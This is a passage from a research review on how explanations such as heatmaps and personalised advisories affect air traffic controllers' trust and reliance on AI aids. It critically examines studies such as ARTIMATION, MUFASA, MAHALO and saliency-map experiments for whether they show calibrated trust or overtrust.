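The sizes of the gaps also fit this reading. They are too small for a five-point scale on which nine experts differed by a full point, so the researchers may have converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. If so, the gaps would be about 0.8 and 0.4 points on the original scale. A gap of 0.8 for experts and 0.4 for students, both in favour of the plain display, would agree with the 2024 finding that only the experts' preference was significant.

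The published accounts cannot all be correct if they describe the same ratings. The journal article may have reversed its labels, but the error may instead be in the earlier papers, or the researchers may have used a different set of ratings. According to the article's summary of the interviews, experts also favoured the plain display, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that participants were more willing to use the heatmap regardless of expertise.

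The individual ratings would settle the question. The article lists three public datasets, but one of them, ARTIMATION's *Heatmatrix and Heatmap Layers and Alternatives* (2022), contains only heatmap images and the layers used to make them, not participants' answers. The files of ARTIMATION's *D6.2Validation report* (2022) can be accessed only with permission. Until someone checks the ratings, the claim that controllers were more willing to use the heatmap is not safe to cite as evidence for the heatmap.

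### The workload result

The journal article also reports that the EEG workload index was lower with the heatmap (F(1,19) = 5.221, p = 0.034). The same calculation as before gives an average gap of about 0.17 on the index. Participants differed from one another by much more (standard deviation about 0.68), but comparing each person with themselves removes most of that variation.

The contradiction in the questionnaire results may not extend to the EEG data. In both the 2024 paper and the journal article, the approach-withdrawal index, a rough measure of whether someone feels drawn to what they see, favoured the heatmap over the plain display, though not significantly in either. The workload result is still fragile because it rests on one scenario per display, and Cartocci and colleagues tested the effect of the display on four outcomes. None of the p values was below 0.0125, the threshold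 under a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests.

Many controllers, however, told the researchers that the more detailed displays could increase their workload in operations, because they would need more time to analyse and double-check advice. The index may accurately reflect the effort people made in a quiet simulation, and the controllers may still be right about a busy sector.

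### Why the experiment cannot measure calibration

None of the three papers describes the aid giving wrong advice or changing in reliability, and most controllers said the algorithm's solutions were good. The students' higher trust could therefore have been overtrust or a fair judgement of a good algorithm, and the experts' lower trust could have been reasonable caution or unjustified distrust.

The researchers also reported no data on performance. They could have compared the solutions that participants drew with the advice to see how often people followed it, and run those solutions through a simulator to see whether they were safe. Even with these analyses, it would be hard to tell how much the advice had changed participants' minds, because they did not record a plan before seeing it.

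The interviews suggest that a better experiment should look at how people respond to advice that differs from their own solution. Participants said such advice made them think twice or doubt themselves, and students mentioned this most often. The researchers also observed that experts tended to favor their own solution unless the algorithm's was better, while students gave both solutions equal standing. The students' openness helps when the algorithm has found something they missed, but it could lead them to abandon a safe plan when the algorithm is wrong.

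### Explanations for an inaccurate runway aid

A smaller study, *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI* (Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues, 2023), came closer to testing overtrust. It examined an aid that predicts which runway exit a landing aircraft will use. The aid listed the three features that contributed most to each prediction. Such a list is closer to an attribution map than to a trajectory density map. Twelve participants completed 67 trials involving unusual situations on final approach, while the researchers collected questionnaire, behavioural and physiological data.

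When participants considered the aid more transparent, they trusted it more, but they also had a higher cognitive load and were more complacent, meaning they relied on automation without checking it enough. The aid's predictions were not very accurate, which suggests that feeling they understood the aid raised participants' trust regardless of how well it performed.

The study does not prove that the explanations caused overtrust, because the result concerns how transparent the aid seemed to participants, and people who already trust an aid may be more inclined to call it transparent. With about five or six trials per person, a few trusting participants could also have strongly influenced the result. It is still a reason for caution about judging a heatmap by trust ratings alone.

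The rise in cognitive load also contrasts with the lower EEG workload that Cartocci and colleagues reported for their heatmap. Both findings can be true because the tasks, explanations and measures differed. Neither finding supports a general rule that explanations make a controller's work easier.

### When controllers want an explanation

TAPAS, another European project, studied when explanations are useful; it did not compare displays. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe simulations of two tasks with Spanish operational staff.

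In the first task, flow managers looked for sectors that would have too much traffic the next day. A neural network proposed delays for individual flights, and a decision tree trained to imitate the network gave reasons for and against each delay. The managers considered the explanations appropriate but found that the tool gave more detail than they needed for daily work, such as how the solution had developed at each step. They thought this detail would probably be useful for training and certification.

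The managers already trusted CASA, the Eurocontrol algorithm that automatically assigns delays to flights, even though it comes with no explanations. They accepted it because it solved the problem. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was based on the algorithm's performance rather than its process.

The second task was conflict resolution in two high-altitude sectors near Madrid. The tool listed the aircraft in conflict, the time remaining, the closest distance and a ranked set of possible instructions, but did not explain how its model had chosen them. Controllers said this was enough. They had little time to read more, and most thought more information would not have changed their understanding. They most wanted to see the effect of a proposed solution before deciding. Valle and colleagues consider such a preview more valuable than an explanation. That may be one reason the ARTIMATION experts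 liked the plain display, which showed the new path and the resulting distance.

Controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with if those solutions solved the conflict, which is not necessarily over-reliance. In some simulations, the system malfunctioned while carrying out its own solutions, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained staff, and they do not describe the malfunctions in detail. A system that stops resolving conflicts is probably easier to notice than one that recommends a plausible turn of 15 degrees when 20 are needed.

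The TAPAS findings come from questionnaires, observation and discussions, without a comparison group using the same tool without explanations. They are therefore better evidence of what controllers want than of how explanations affect them. The preferences reported in TAPAS match those from the ARTIMATION interviews, in which participants thought detailed displays were more useful for training and planning than for urgent decisions. Hurter and colleagues similarly recommended in 2022 that controllers learn the tool with explanations, then use the simplest display in operations and call up more detail on request. Neither project tested whether controllers trained this way would later notice more bad advice.

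ARTIMATION's successor, TRUSTY, is about remote digital towers, where controllers manage an airport from another location. In the 2024 paper, Hurter and colleagues say the project aims to make AI in these towers more transparent and trustworthy, but they give no results. The Toulouse findings may not apply there, because tower controllers often must act immediately. For busy towers, Cartocci and colleagues suggest that colour-coded alerts or minimal overlays may work better than a full heatmap.

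## Whether advice that matches a controller's own thinking gains more trust

An advisory can match a controller's thinking in its solution or in its reasons. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on advice tailored to individual controllers, points out that either match can occur without the other. Suppose a controller plans to turn aircraft A right to keep it clear of B. If the aid recommends the same turn because its model predicts a conflict between A and C, only the solutions match. If the aid identifies the conflict between A and B but recommends a climb, only the reasons match.

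A heatmap is supposed to show what the advice was based on, so the idea that an intuitive heatmap earns trust is about advice whose reasons match the controller's own. Most experiments with controllers have instead tested advice whose solution matches the controller's own. Controllers generally agreed more with advice that resembled what they would have done, and often accepted more of it. None of these experiments compared controllers' trust after matching and non-matching advice.

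### Advice copied from the controllers themselves

Researchers in the MUFASA project found a way to produce matching advice without building an aid. They recorded controllers' own solutions and later presented them as computer advice. The participants were 16 controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, with an average of 2.5 years' experience. As Westin describes it, the experiment had three stages:

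1. The controllers resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. All the aircraft flew at the same level, so controllers could change only headings and speeds.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories.
3. The controllers returned and handled the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict safely in another way, for instance by turning the other aircraft.

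The researchers disguised the repetition by rotating each scenario and renaming the points where aircraft left the sector. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and they rated their agreement with it from 1 to 100 after each scenario.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 256 | 256 |
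| Accepted | 192 (75.0%) | 145 (56.6%) |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.005 for acceptance, 0.001 for agreement and 0.007 for response time). Even when controllers rejected a solution, they responded faster if it was their own (6.0 seconds) than if it was a colleague's (7.2 seconds).

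Heavy traffic raised acceptance from 57.0% to 74.6%, almost as much as a match did. The match also seemed to matter less in heavy traffic. The gap in agreement between controllers' own solutions and their colleagues' was 0.33 standard deviations in heavy traffic and 0.61 in light traffic, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice.

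The researchers had told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Rejecting an advisory therefore meant turning down a workable solution, which can be counted as under-reliance. Controllers rejected 43% of advisories when the solution was a colleague's and 25% when it was their own. The experiment could not measure over-reliance because it included no wrong advice.

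### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected their own earlier solutions about a quarter of the time, in 64 of 256 cases. TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* gives 61 rejections instead, and one chapter of Westin's thesis gives the corresponding acceptance rate of 76.2%. However, the thesis's overall total of 337 accepted advisories is consistent with 64 rejections.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for an explanation in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, which used simulations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. One possibility was that controllers do not solve the same conflict the same way each time. Each participant solved the same conflict between two crossing aircraft four times. Eleven were consistent about whether the aircraft they turned passed in front of or behind the other, but only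 three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay could therefore match a controller's general approach and still differ from what that controller would choose on another day.

Another possibility was that controllers disliked taking advice from a machine. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, which left almost no rejections to compare. But when asked on a sliding scale whose solutions were more like their own, they leaned 19% towards the colleague, even though the solutions were identical. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that a controller's sense of a match depends partly on where they think the advice came from.

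The researchers also tested whether a fuller diagram of the available headings and speeds would help. The nine trainees found the reasoning behind a solution easier to understand with the fuller diagram, but they accepted 72.2% of the advice with either version.

The trainees accepted 77.8% of matching advisories and 66.7% of the others, which the paper says replicates the effect of matching advice. With 18 advisories of each kind, they accepted 14 matching advisories and 12 of the others. A difference of two advisories is too small to confirm the MUFASA result, and the difference between conditions was not statistically significant.

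### Personal, group and optimised advice

MAHALO, the successor to MUFASA, used real models to generate most of its advice and varied how much of the basis for that advice controllers could see. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers, excluded two because of faulty data, and analysed results from 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers were much more experienced than the MUFASA group, averaging 21 years in Italy and 17 in Sweden.

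Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they returned to supervise an automated agent that handled routine tasks and recommended a heading whenever it detected a conflict. The advice came from one of three sources:

- *Personal* advice followed the controller's own pattern of solutions.
- *Group* advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
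- *Optimised* advice ignored controllers' habits. An algorithm looked for a solution that kept the aircraft separated with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

The researchers combined each type of advice with three displays. The simplest showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a solution-space diagram, which surrounds an aircraft with its possible headings and speeds and marks in red those that would lead to a conflict. The most detailed also had a text explanation that included the advice's target for the closest distance between aircraft. Like a trajectory density map, the diagram describes the traffic rather than what happened inside the model.

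Every controller saw all nine combinations for each of two conflicts, which made 18 runs with one advisory each. In conflict A the aircraft's paths crossed at 68 degrees, and in conflict B at 134 degrees. The type of advice made a difference, but the type that controllers preferred changed:

| Simulation | Agreement ratings | Average change controllers made to the planned separation |
|---|---|---|
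| Italy, conflict A | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference between types | No significant difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group above optimised | Largest for optimised |

Personal advice did not do best everywhere, as it should have if it had reliably matched what controllers wanted. In Italy's conflict A, controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice, probably because the personal advice was a poor copy. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an early account of the project by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, described the personal advice as an exact replay of the controller's solution. By the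 final experiment, the researchers were deriving it from patterns in six attempts at each conflict, because they had too little data to train a reliable network for each person. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, the direction of the turn and the distance they left.

The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early and used a turn of about 15 degrees, while in Sweden it came later than most controllers would have acted and aimed for 3 to 4 miles more separation. Because "optimised" described two rather different aids, the reversal between countries is weak evidence of a difference between Italian and Swedish controllers.

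The results are more consistent when sorted by how similar controllers thought the advice was to their own solutions. In all three conflicts where the type of advice affected agreement, controllers agreed most with the types they rated most similar. This evidence is weaker than it seems because controllers gave both ratings at the same time, and those who liked an advisory may have been inclined to rate it as more similar.

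### More detail made differences easier to see

The amount of detail had no significant main effect on any measure, and ratings were slightly better for the simpler displays. Westin and colleagues found that the distance each controller preferred to leave between aircraft may explain this.

Suppose two controllers see an advisory that aims for 10.5 miles, when one usually leaves about 10 miles and the other about 6. If the display shows only a line, both see a reasonable turn. If it also shows the target distance, the first controller sees a familiar margin, while the second sees an unnecessarily large detour and reduces the turn. When their results are combined, the extra detail may appear to have no effect.

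To test this, the researchers split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual distance was to the target of the optimised advice. In Italy's conflict B, with the most detailed display, the median change to the planned distance was zero in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the other. The corresponding figures for Sweden's conflict B were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

In Italy's conflict A, the amount of detail in the display might have affected whether controllers agreed with the advice. When the display showed only a line, controllers whose preferences were farther from the advice agreed with it more than those whose preferences were closer (p = 0.031). With the most detailed display, the closer group agreed more, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.094). As the display became more detailed, the closer group's responses generally stayed the same or improved.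 The farther group's responses tended to get worse, except in Sweden's conflict B.

These comparisons are exploratory. Seven measures, two conflicts at each of two sites and three displays allow 84 comparisons between the groups, and about four would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The paper reports 11 significant differences, 10 of which favour the closer group, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the measures are related, and the groups were small. Each group had nine controllers in Italy and seven in Sweden. The dividing line was also arbitrary. For Italy's conflict B, controllers whose usual distances were 1.0 and 1.1 miles from the target could fall in different groups.

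If the explanation is right, detail helped controllers to be selective, but according to their own preferences. Both 6 miles and 10.5 miles are legal, so a controller who changes the larger distance to the smaller one is correcting a difference in style. The experiment does not show whether the same display would help that controller notice a turn too small to be safe.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws design guidelines from MAHALO. It warns that transparency can reduce acceptance by showing how the aid's approach differs from the controller's, and recommends explanations mainly for cases of disagreement. It also concludes that personalised advice with little transparency brings the greatest benefits, since transparency is unnecessary "as long as the system is doing the right thing". The data give this conclusion little support, because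 the simpler displays were not significantly better and personalised advice was not always preferred. The conclusion also assumes that controllers can tell when the system is doing the right thing, which is what explanations are meant to help them do.

### Acceptance and agreement without a trust score

The MUFASA results include acceptance, agreement, response time and ratings of traffic difficulty, but no trust rating. In MAHALO, Bonelli and colleagues planned to ask about trust in a questionnaire at the end of the session, when each controller would have seen every type of advice with every display, so one answer could not show which combination had earned more trust. The Swedish follow-up to MUFASA did use a trust questionnaire, but each run mixed matching and non-matching advice, so its scores cannot show whether controllers trusted matching advice more.

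Accepting an advisory is a poor measure of trusting it. Bonelli and colleagues note that time pressure might make a controller accept a solution they disagree with, and two participants in the Swedish follow-up said they had accepted advisories despite disagreeing. One participant said they had followed all the suggestions because they had no reason to distrust them.

Agreement concerns one advisory rather than the aid as a whole, so it does not measure trust either. Neither measure shows whether trust was calibrated, because the researchers did not vary how often the advice was right.

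### When the reasons match

Fennedy and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight participants from four countries to learn what controllers would want to know about an aid's reasons. The participants imagined a busy sector in which an AI system recommended turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers then asked how they would respond in 11 situations, such as agreeing with the advice, disagreeing with it or having to explain it to a supervisor.

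As reported earlier, all eight would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven would not need an explanation. When they disagreed with the advice, they were more likely to reject it than accept it, and only half wanted to know the reasons for it. One said that someone who has already rejected an advisory does not need an explanation, while another thought an explanation could completely change their decision. Six wanted an explanation when the system gave different advice for two conflicts that looked alike to them.

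These answers suggest that controllers are least interested in the reasons for a solution when it already looks right. This is a problem for any display of reasons, because those are the cases in which controllers would not otherwise notice that the system's reasons differ from their own. Some are also uninterested once they have decided that the solution is wrong. The study is small, though, and describes what people expected to do in an imagined situation, so they might behave differently with an advisory on the screen.

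Procter and colleagues report preliminary findings from Project Bluebird sessions that come closer to testing a match in reasons. The project is a partnership between NATS, a British air traffic control provider, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers watched two computer agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. Hawk follows rules and chooses one instruction at a time, while Falcon works out the best plans for several aircraft together. For any selected aircraft, the display circled the others that the agent had treated as limiting where that aircraft could safely go.

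The controllers compared these circles with their own judgement, much as they might with a heatmap. In one case, Hawk marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers objected that "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At that rate the gap shrinks by only one mile every five minutes. The mismatch helped them work out that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft following one another.

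This diagnosis was possible because the circles came from the agents' own procedures for choosing instructions. If an attribution map highlighted the wrong aircraft, it would be unclear whether the model or the map was at fault.

Identifying the right aircraft was not enough for the agent to earn controllers' trust. Controllers also asked whether its instructions were what a competent colleague would have given. For example, they could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation, and called this "over controlling". Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe agent if its work falls short of their professional standards.

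The sessions support the idea that controllers judge an aid partly by whether its reasons match their own, but they do not show how much a match raises trust. The paper does not report the number of controllers, any trust ratings, or a comparison with a display that lacked the circles. The participants were also observing, so they did not have to accept or reject any advice.

### When agreement is good evidence

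Controllers often have good reason to trust advice more when it matches their own plan. Two people who reach the same answer separately are less likely to be wrong than either would be alone, and the same applies to a controller and an aid if they tend to make different mistakes. As in the earlier calculation for heatmaps, the value of a match depends on how often it occurs when the advice is wrong.

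Suppose that a controller and an aid each judge whether a certain turn would be safe in 1,000 conflicts. The controller is wrong in 50 and the aid in 100. The table compares what happens if their errors are unrelated, if they share 40 errors, and if the aid simply copies the controller and so makes the same 50 errors:

| | Unrelated errors | 40 shared errors | Aid copies controller |
|---|---|---|---|
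| Both right | 855 | 890 | 950 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Only the controller wrong | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the aid wrong | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| **Share right when they agree** | **99.4%** | **95.7%** | **95.0%** |

The controller alone is right 95% of the time, which means 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the controller's, the controller is right 99.4% of the time when the two agree, and disagreement gives the controller a chance to catch 45 of the 50 mistakes. If the aid also makes 40 of those mistakes, agreement raises the 95% figure by less than a percentage point, and disagreement exposes only 10 mistakes. An aid that copies the controller never disagrees, so it can't expose any mistakes.

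A controller and an aid can make the same error because both rely on the same inaccurate wind forecast, or because both assume that an unusually heavy aircraft will climb at its usual rate. An aid trained on controllers' past decisions may also learn their bad habits. Personalised advice is especially prone to shared errors because it is designed to resemble one person's decisions. In their follow-up to MUFASA, Westin and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not indicate how good a decision is, and that such advice will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin's thesis adds that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how reliable they are.

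Even a faithful heatmap can match the controller's view when the advice is wrong, so matching reasons do not solve the problem. Fennedy and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. This bias could lead a controller to check such an advisory less carefully.

Advice that matches a controller's own thinking also helps less than its high acceptance rate suggests. When a controller accepts a turn they had already chosen, the aircraft fly the same paths as they would without the aid. The controller may save a second or feel more confident, but the aid can improve the solution only when it recommends something different. Cocchioni and colleagues therefore advise against making imitation the main aim. They recommend that future systems look for better solutions, take controllers' preferences into account where possible and explain any departure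 from those preferences.

The follow-up paper proposes combining the two aims in a new aid that first gives advice closely matching each controller's habits, then gradually introduces different and better solutions once the controller trusts it. None of the experiments tested this plan, and it could easily produce overtrust. A controller who had accepted 200 matching advisories would know that the aid could reproduce familiar solutions, but would have no record of how often it was right when it recommended something else.

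## How plausible heatmaps affect trust and the acceptance of wrong advice

Outside air traffic control, researchers have varied which areas a heatmap highlights, and some have also made the AI give wrong answers. These experiments come closer to testing whether a plausible heatmap produces overtrust. However, most participants were students or paid online volunteers who looked at photographs, so the results are better evidence of the effects heatmaps can have than of how often those effects would occur in controllers.

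### Highlights that make sense and highlights that do not

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, asked 60 students to review the output of a simulated classifier that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. For each of 40 photographs, the researchers drew two versions of the highlights by hand, one marking telling features, such as eyes, ears and paws, and the other marking background trees or a patch of fur. Before the study, they showed the drawings to 14 other people and revised or dropped any that too few rated as intended.

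Each student saw a classifier that was right for either 95% or 70% of the photographs and that gave sensible highlights, senseless highlights or none. The students then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or highlights, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. Finally, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

Senseless highlights made the classifier seem less accurate than it was. Students who saw them predicted fewer right answers than students who saw sensible highlights (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001), and their direct estimates of its accuracy were also lower than those of students who saw none (p < 0.05). Sensible highlights did not make the classifier seem more accurate than no highlights did, but with only about 20 students per type of highlight, the experiment could have missed a modest increase.

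The data fit better with the idea that implausible maps lower confidence in an AI than with the idea that plausible maps raise it. Without the group that saw no highlights, the data would have suggested the latter. Some of the students' extra doubt may have been reasonable, since a classifier that recognises dogs by the trees behind them could easily fail on new photographs. The experiment could not measure whether people accept wrong advice, because anyone can see whether a photograph shows a cat.

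*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 visual logic puzzles with an AI they knew had been right about 76% of the time. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a heatmap or a written rationale. Accuracy improved after the AI's answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only after the explanation. Because the explanation always came last, part of the rise in confidence may have come from having a third look at the puzzle.

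Explanations can also raise trust ratings directly. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who score sleep recordings. Their average trust rating was 8.8 for an AI with explanations and 7.3 for one without, while their confidence in their own scoring averaged 8.4. The researchers also identified a participant who performed poorly and seemed to trust the AI too much, which the higher average alone would not have shown.

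Some newer experiments measure outcomes that cannot reveal this problem. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) adds written explanations to heatmaps for inspecting circuit boards, and its primary outcomes are perceived understanding and perceived trust. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies how much of a heatmap is correct, from 100% down to 55%, but its main outcome is how well people can predict the AI's answers.

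### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. It covers performance measures such as accuracy, speed and agreement with the AI, and excludes studies that only collected trust ratings or used simulated maps.

Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 26 reported a benefit, 33 reported no effect and 14 reported a cost. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and a cost in another. They don't measure the size of the effects. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of performance, and fewer than one in ten used experts in the subject of the images.

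How closely a heatmap matched the areas people would select was a poor predictor of its usefulness. Even badly distorting a map often made little difference. In Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), for example, people estimated ages from photographs of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. Well-placed maps could also do harm by leading people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right (Maehigashi et al., 2023).

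The task affected the results more than the heatmap did. Müller distinguishes tasks in which people judge the AI, such as predicting its answers or looking for faults, from tasks in which they judge the image, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease. Heatmaps helped more often when people were judging the AI, mostly in cases where it was wrong. When people were judging the image, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right.

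Heatmaps most consistently helped people find biased models. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after seeing its heatmaps, as Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) recount in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The heatmaps improved calibration here by lowering trust in an untrustworthy model.

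Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020, 2022) asked people whether they would recommend a model for sale. When shown heatmaps, people were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a sound one, although they did not reject the biased model completely. The maps did not help them recognise models with random weights or models trained on wrong labels. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and look at the model's answers. Balayn and colleagues (2022) found that some AI developers stopped searching for faults after a few examples seemed to reveal one.

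Maps are much less useful when a model relies on the right part of an image but classifies it wrongly. Colin and colleagues (2022) found that maps did not help people predict which of two similar fox species a model would identify. Even when maps help people understand a model, the gain can be small. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new photographs. Those who had studied examples with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who had studied the same examples without maps (p = 0.045).

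An engineer who reviews many heatmaps to find out whether a model relies on the wrong aircraft is judging the AI, while a controller with one advisory has to judge both the traffic and the advice. Müller counts accepting or rejecting an AI's answer as judging the AI, but acknowledges that the boundary is thin. Heatmaps generally had better results in tasks that involve judging the AI, but not when people had to accept or reject its answer. Three of the five publications that tested this task reported that heatmaps increased agreement with the AI without making people more accurate.

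Expertise did not reliably protect people from this effect. Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that maps helped doctors diagnose a disease when it was present but also led them to diagnose it in normal images. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones, the opposite of calibrated trust.

### Equal trust in maps of unequal value

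The 2025 experiment by Kares and colleagues shows how little trust ratings may reveal about a map's value. The participants were 166 people, mostly graduates in information or communication technology. Each saw maps made by one of three methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or a perturbation method called LIME. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants looked at three photographs with maps and estimated how often the classifier would recognise that object. They also predicted whether it would be right about six more photographs. Adding the reported differences to the Grad-CAM averages gives these results:

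| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Trust was almost the same in all three groups, although the confidence intervals allow a true difference of up to about 0.4 points. Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than either alternative. Guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely change when the model's weights are randomized, produced about as much trust as the other methods.

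Every group in the experiment saw maps, so it cannot show whether any of the methods raised trust. Participants also judged the classifier without using its advice to make their own decisions.

One result is more favourable to plausible maps than the findings in Müller's review. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, participants estimated the model's accuracy better for objects on which more of the highlighting fell. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of highlighting on the object was associated with an error about 1.4 to 1.8 points smaller. There were only 12 kinds of object, so some other difference between them could explain this.

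### The baggage-screening experiment

*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmaps on a simulated aviation security task. The study analysed data from 280 US adults, recruited online, who checked X-ray images of bags with an AI that looked for objects such as guns, knives and scissors.

Everyone screened 39 bags. The AI was right about the first 12, wrong about the next 3 and right about the last 24. For half the groups, the three errors were false alarms, which would waste time in a real airport. For the others, they were misses, which could let a weapon through. The researchers chose bags in which the errors were easy to notice.

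For each bag, participants said whether they agreed with the AI and could then open the bag. Opening it revealed the correct answer but used up 10 seconds of a 30-minute limit. They earned a bonus for every correct result.

Some participants saw an attribution map, others saw two similar objects from the AI's training images, and a control group saw no explanation. Those with explanations received them for every bag, only for difficult bags, or only on request.

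Among people who saw the same display for every bag, those given a heatmap agreed with the AI about as often as those given no explanation (p = 0.496). Those given similar examples agreed more often than either group. Neither decision accuracy nor any of the 12 trust questionnaire items differed significantly between people with and without explanations.

When the AI made its three errors, people in the heatmap groups agreed with the wrong answers less often than people shown similar examples (odds ratio 0.30, p = 0.0001) and made more accurate decisions. For instance, if people shown similar examples had accepted 20% of the wrong answers, an odds ratio of 0.30 would mean that people with the heatmap accepted about 7%.

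Wang and colleagues suggest that the heatmap made people more careful by showing that the AI had focused on the wrong area. But the analysis that included people without explanations found no significant evidence that the effect of the display changed during the errors (p = 0.203). Similar examples may instead have increased over-reliance, while the heatmap made no difference.

In addition, only two of the six heatmap groups could have seen a heatmap during the AI's errors, and in one of them the map appeared only on request. When the AI found nothing in a bag, it gave only a line of text, so its misses came without maps. All three errors involved easy bags, so people who received explanations only for difficult bags saw none either. Because the analysis pooled all six groups, it cannot show that seeing a misplaced highlight made people more careful.

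The experiment changed the type of error and the type of explanation together, which also makes it hard to judge the effect of severity. Although misses are more dangerous, people who encountered them rated the AI as less harmful and as having more integrity than people who encountered false alarms did. They also agreed with it slightly more often afterwards (p = 0.045). This may be because false alarms annoy people more, or because a picture of the AI's mistake is more memorable than a line of text.

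Agreement with the AI fell sharply during the three errors and then returned to about its earlier level. Participants rated the AI more favourably at the end than at the start on nearly every questionnaire item. This is not necessarily overtrust, because the researchers had told them that the AI was 84.7% accurate, and it was right about 36 of the 39 bags (92%).

People who received explanations on request reported more trust at the end than people who received them for every bag (p = 0.015). They also opened more bags during the errors (p = 0.027), so higher trust does not always mean less checking.

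The experiment is limited as evidence about professional screeners because its participants were novices, the AI's errors were obvious and came in a row, and two-thirds of the bags that the AI judged correctly contained a prohibited object. Professional screeners almost never see a real threat, which may change how they behave. The researchers also excluded one participant who had agreed with all three errors, which they took as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. This exclusion hardly affects the averages, but an experiment on over-reliance should not exclude people for accepting wrong advice. Wang and colleagues have begun a field study with US airport security officers.

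### Why a heatmap might cause overtrust

One proposed cause is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence without judging its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that supports this view. When the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

A more direct test is to replace the explanation with a meaningless one. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that in Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive reviews, highlighted words increased people's trust in the AI's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. Nourani and colleagues found the opposite with senseless highlights on photographs, so highlights alone do not always raise trust. The difference may be that a random word in a review can look relevant, while a highlighted tree next to a dog clearly does not. If so, people check an explanation's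 content only closely enough to reject one that is obviously wrong.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affect people's response to wrong advice, though without heatmaps. The researchers asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and a suitability score from an AI. For three applicants, the score was 40% too low. Explanations made little difference when the score was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, people who saw explanations gave ratings closer to it. The researchers had expected explanations to make the errors more surprising and so easier to reject. Inaccurate scores did violate people's expectations, which reduced their trust, but explanations did not strengthen this reaction.

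*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written explanations from language models. People who found a model's account of its reasoning helpful were more likely to believe wrong answers. This is weaker evidence of causation, because people who already believed an answer may have been more likely to rate its explanation as helpful.

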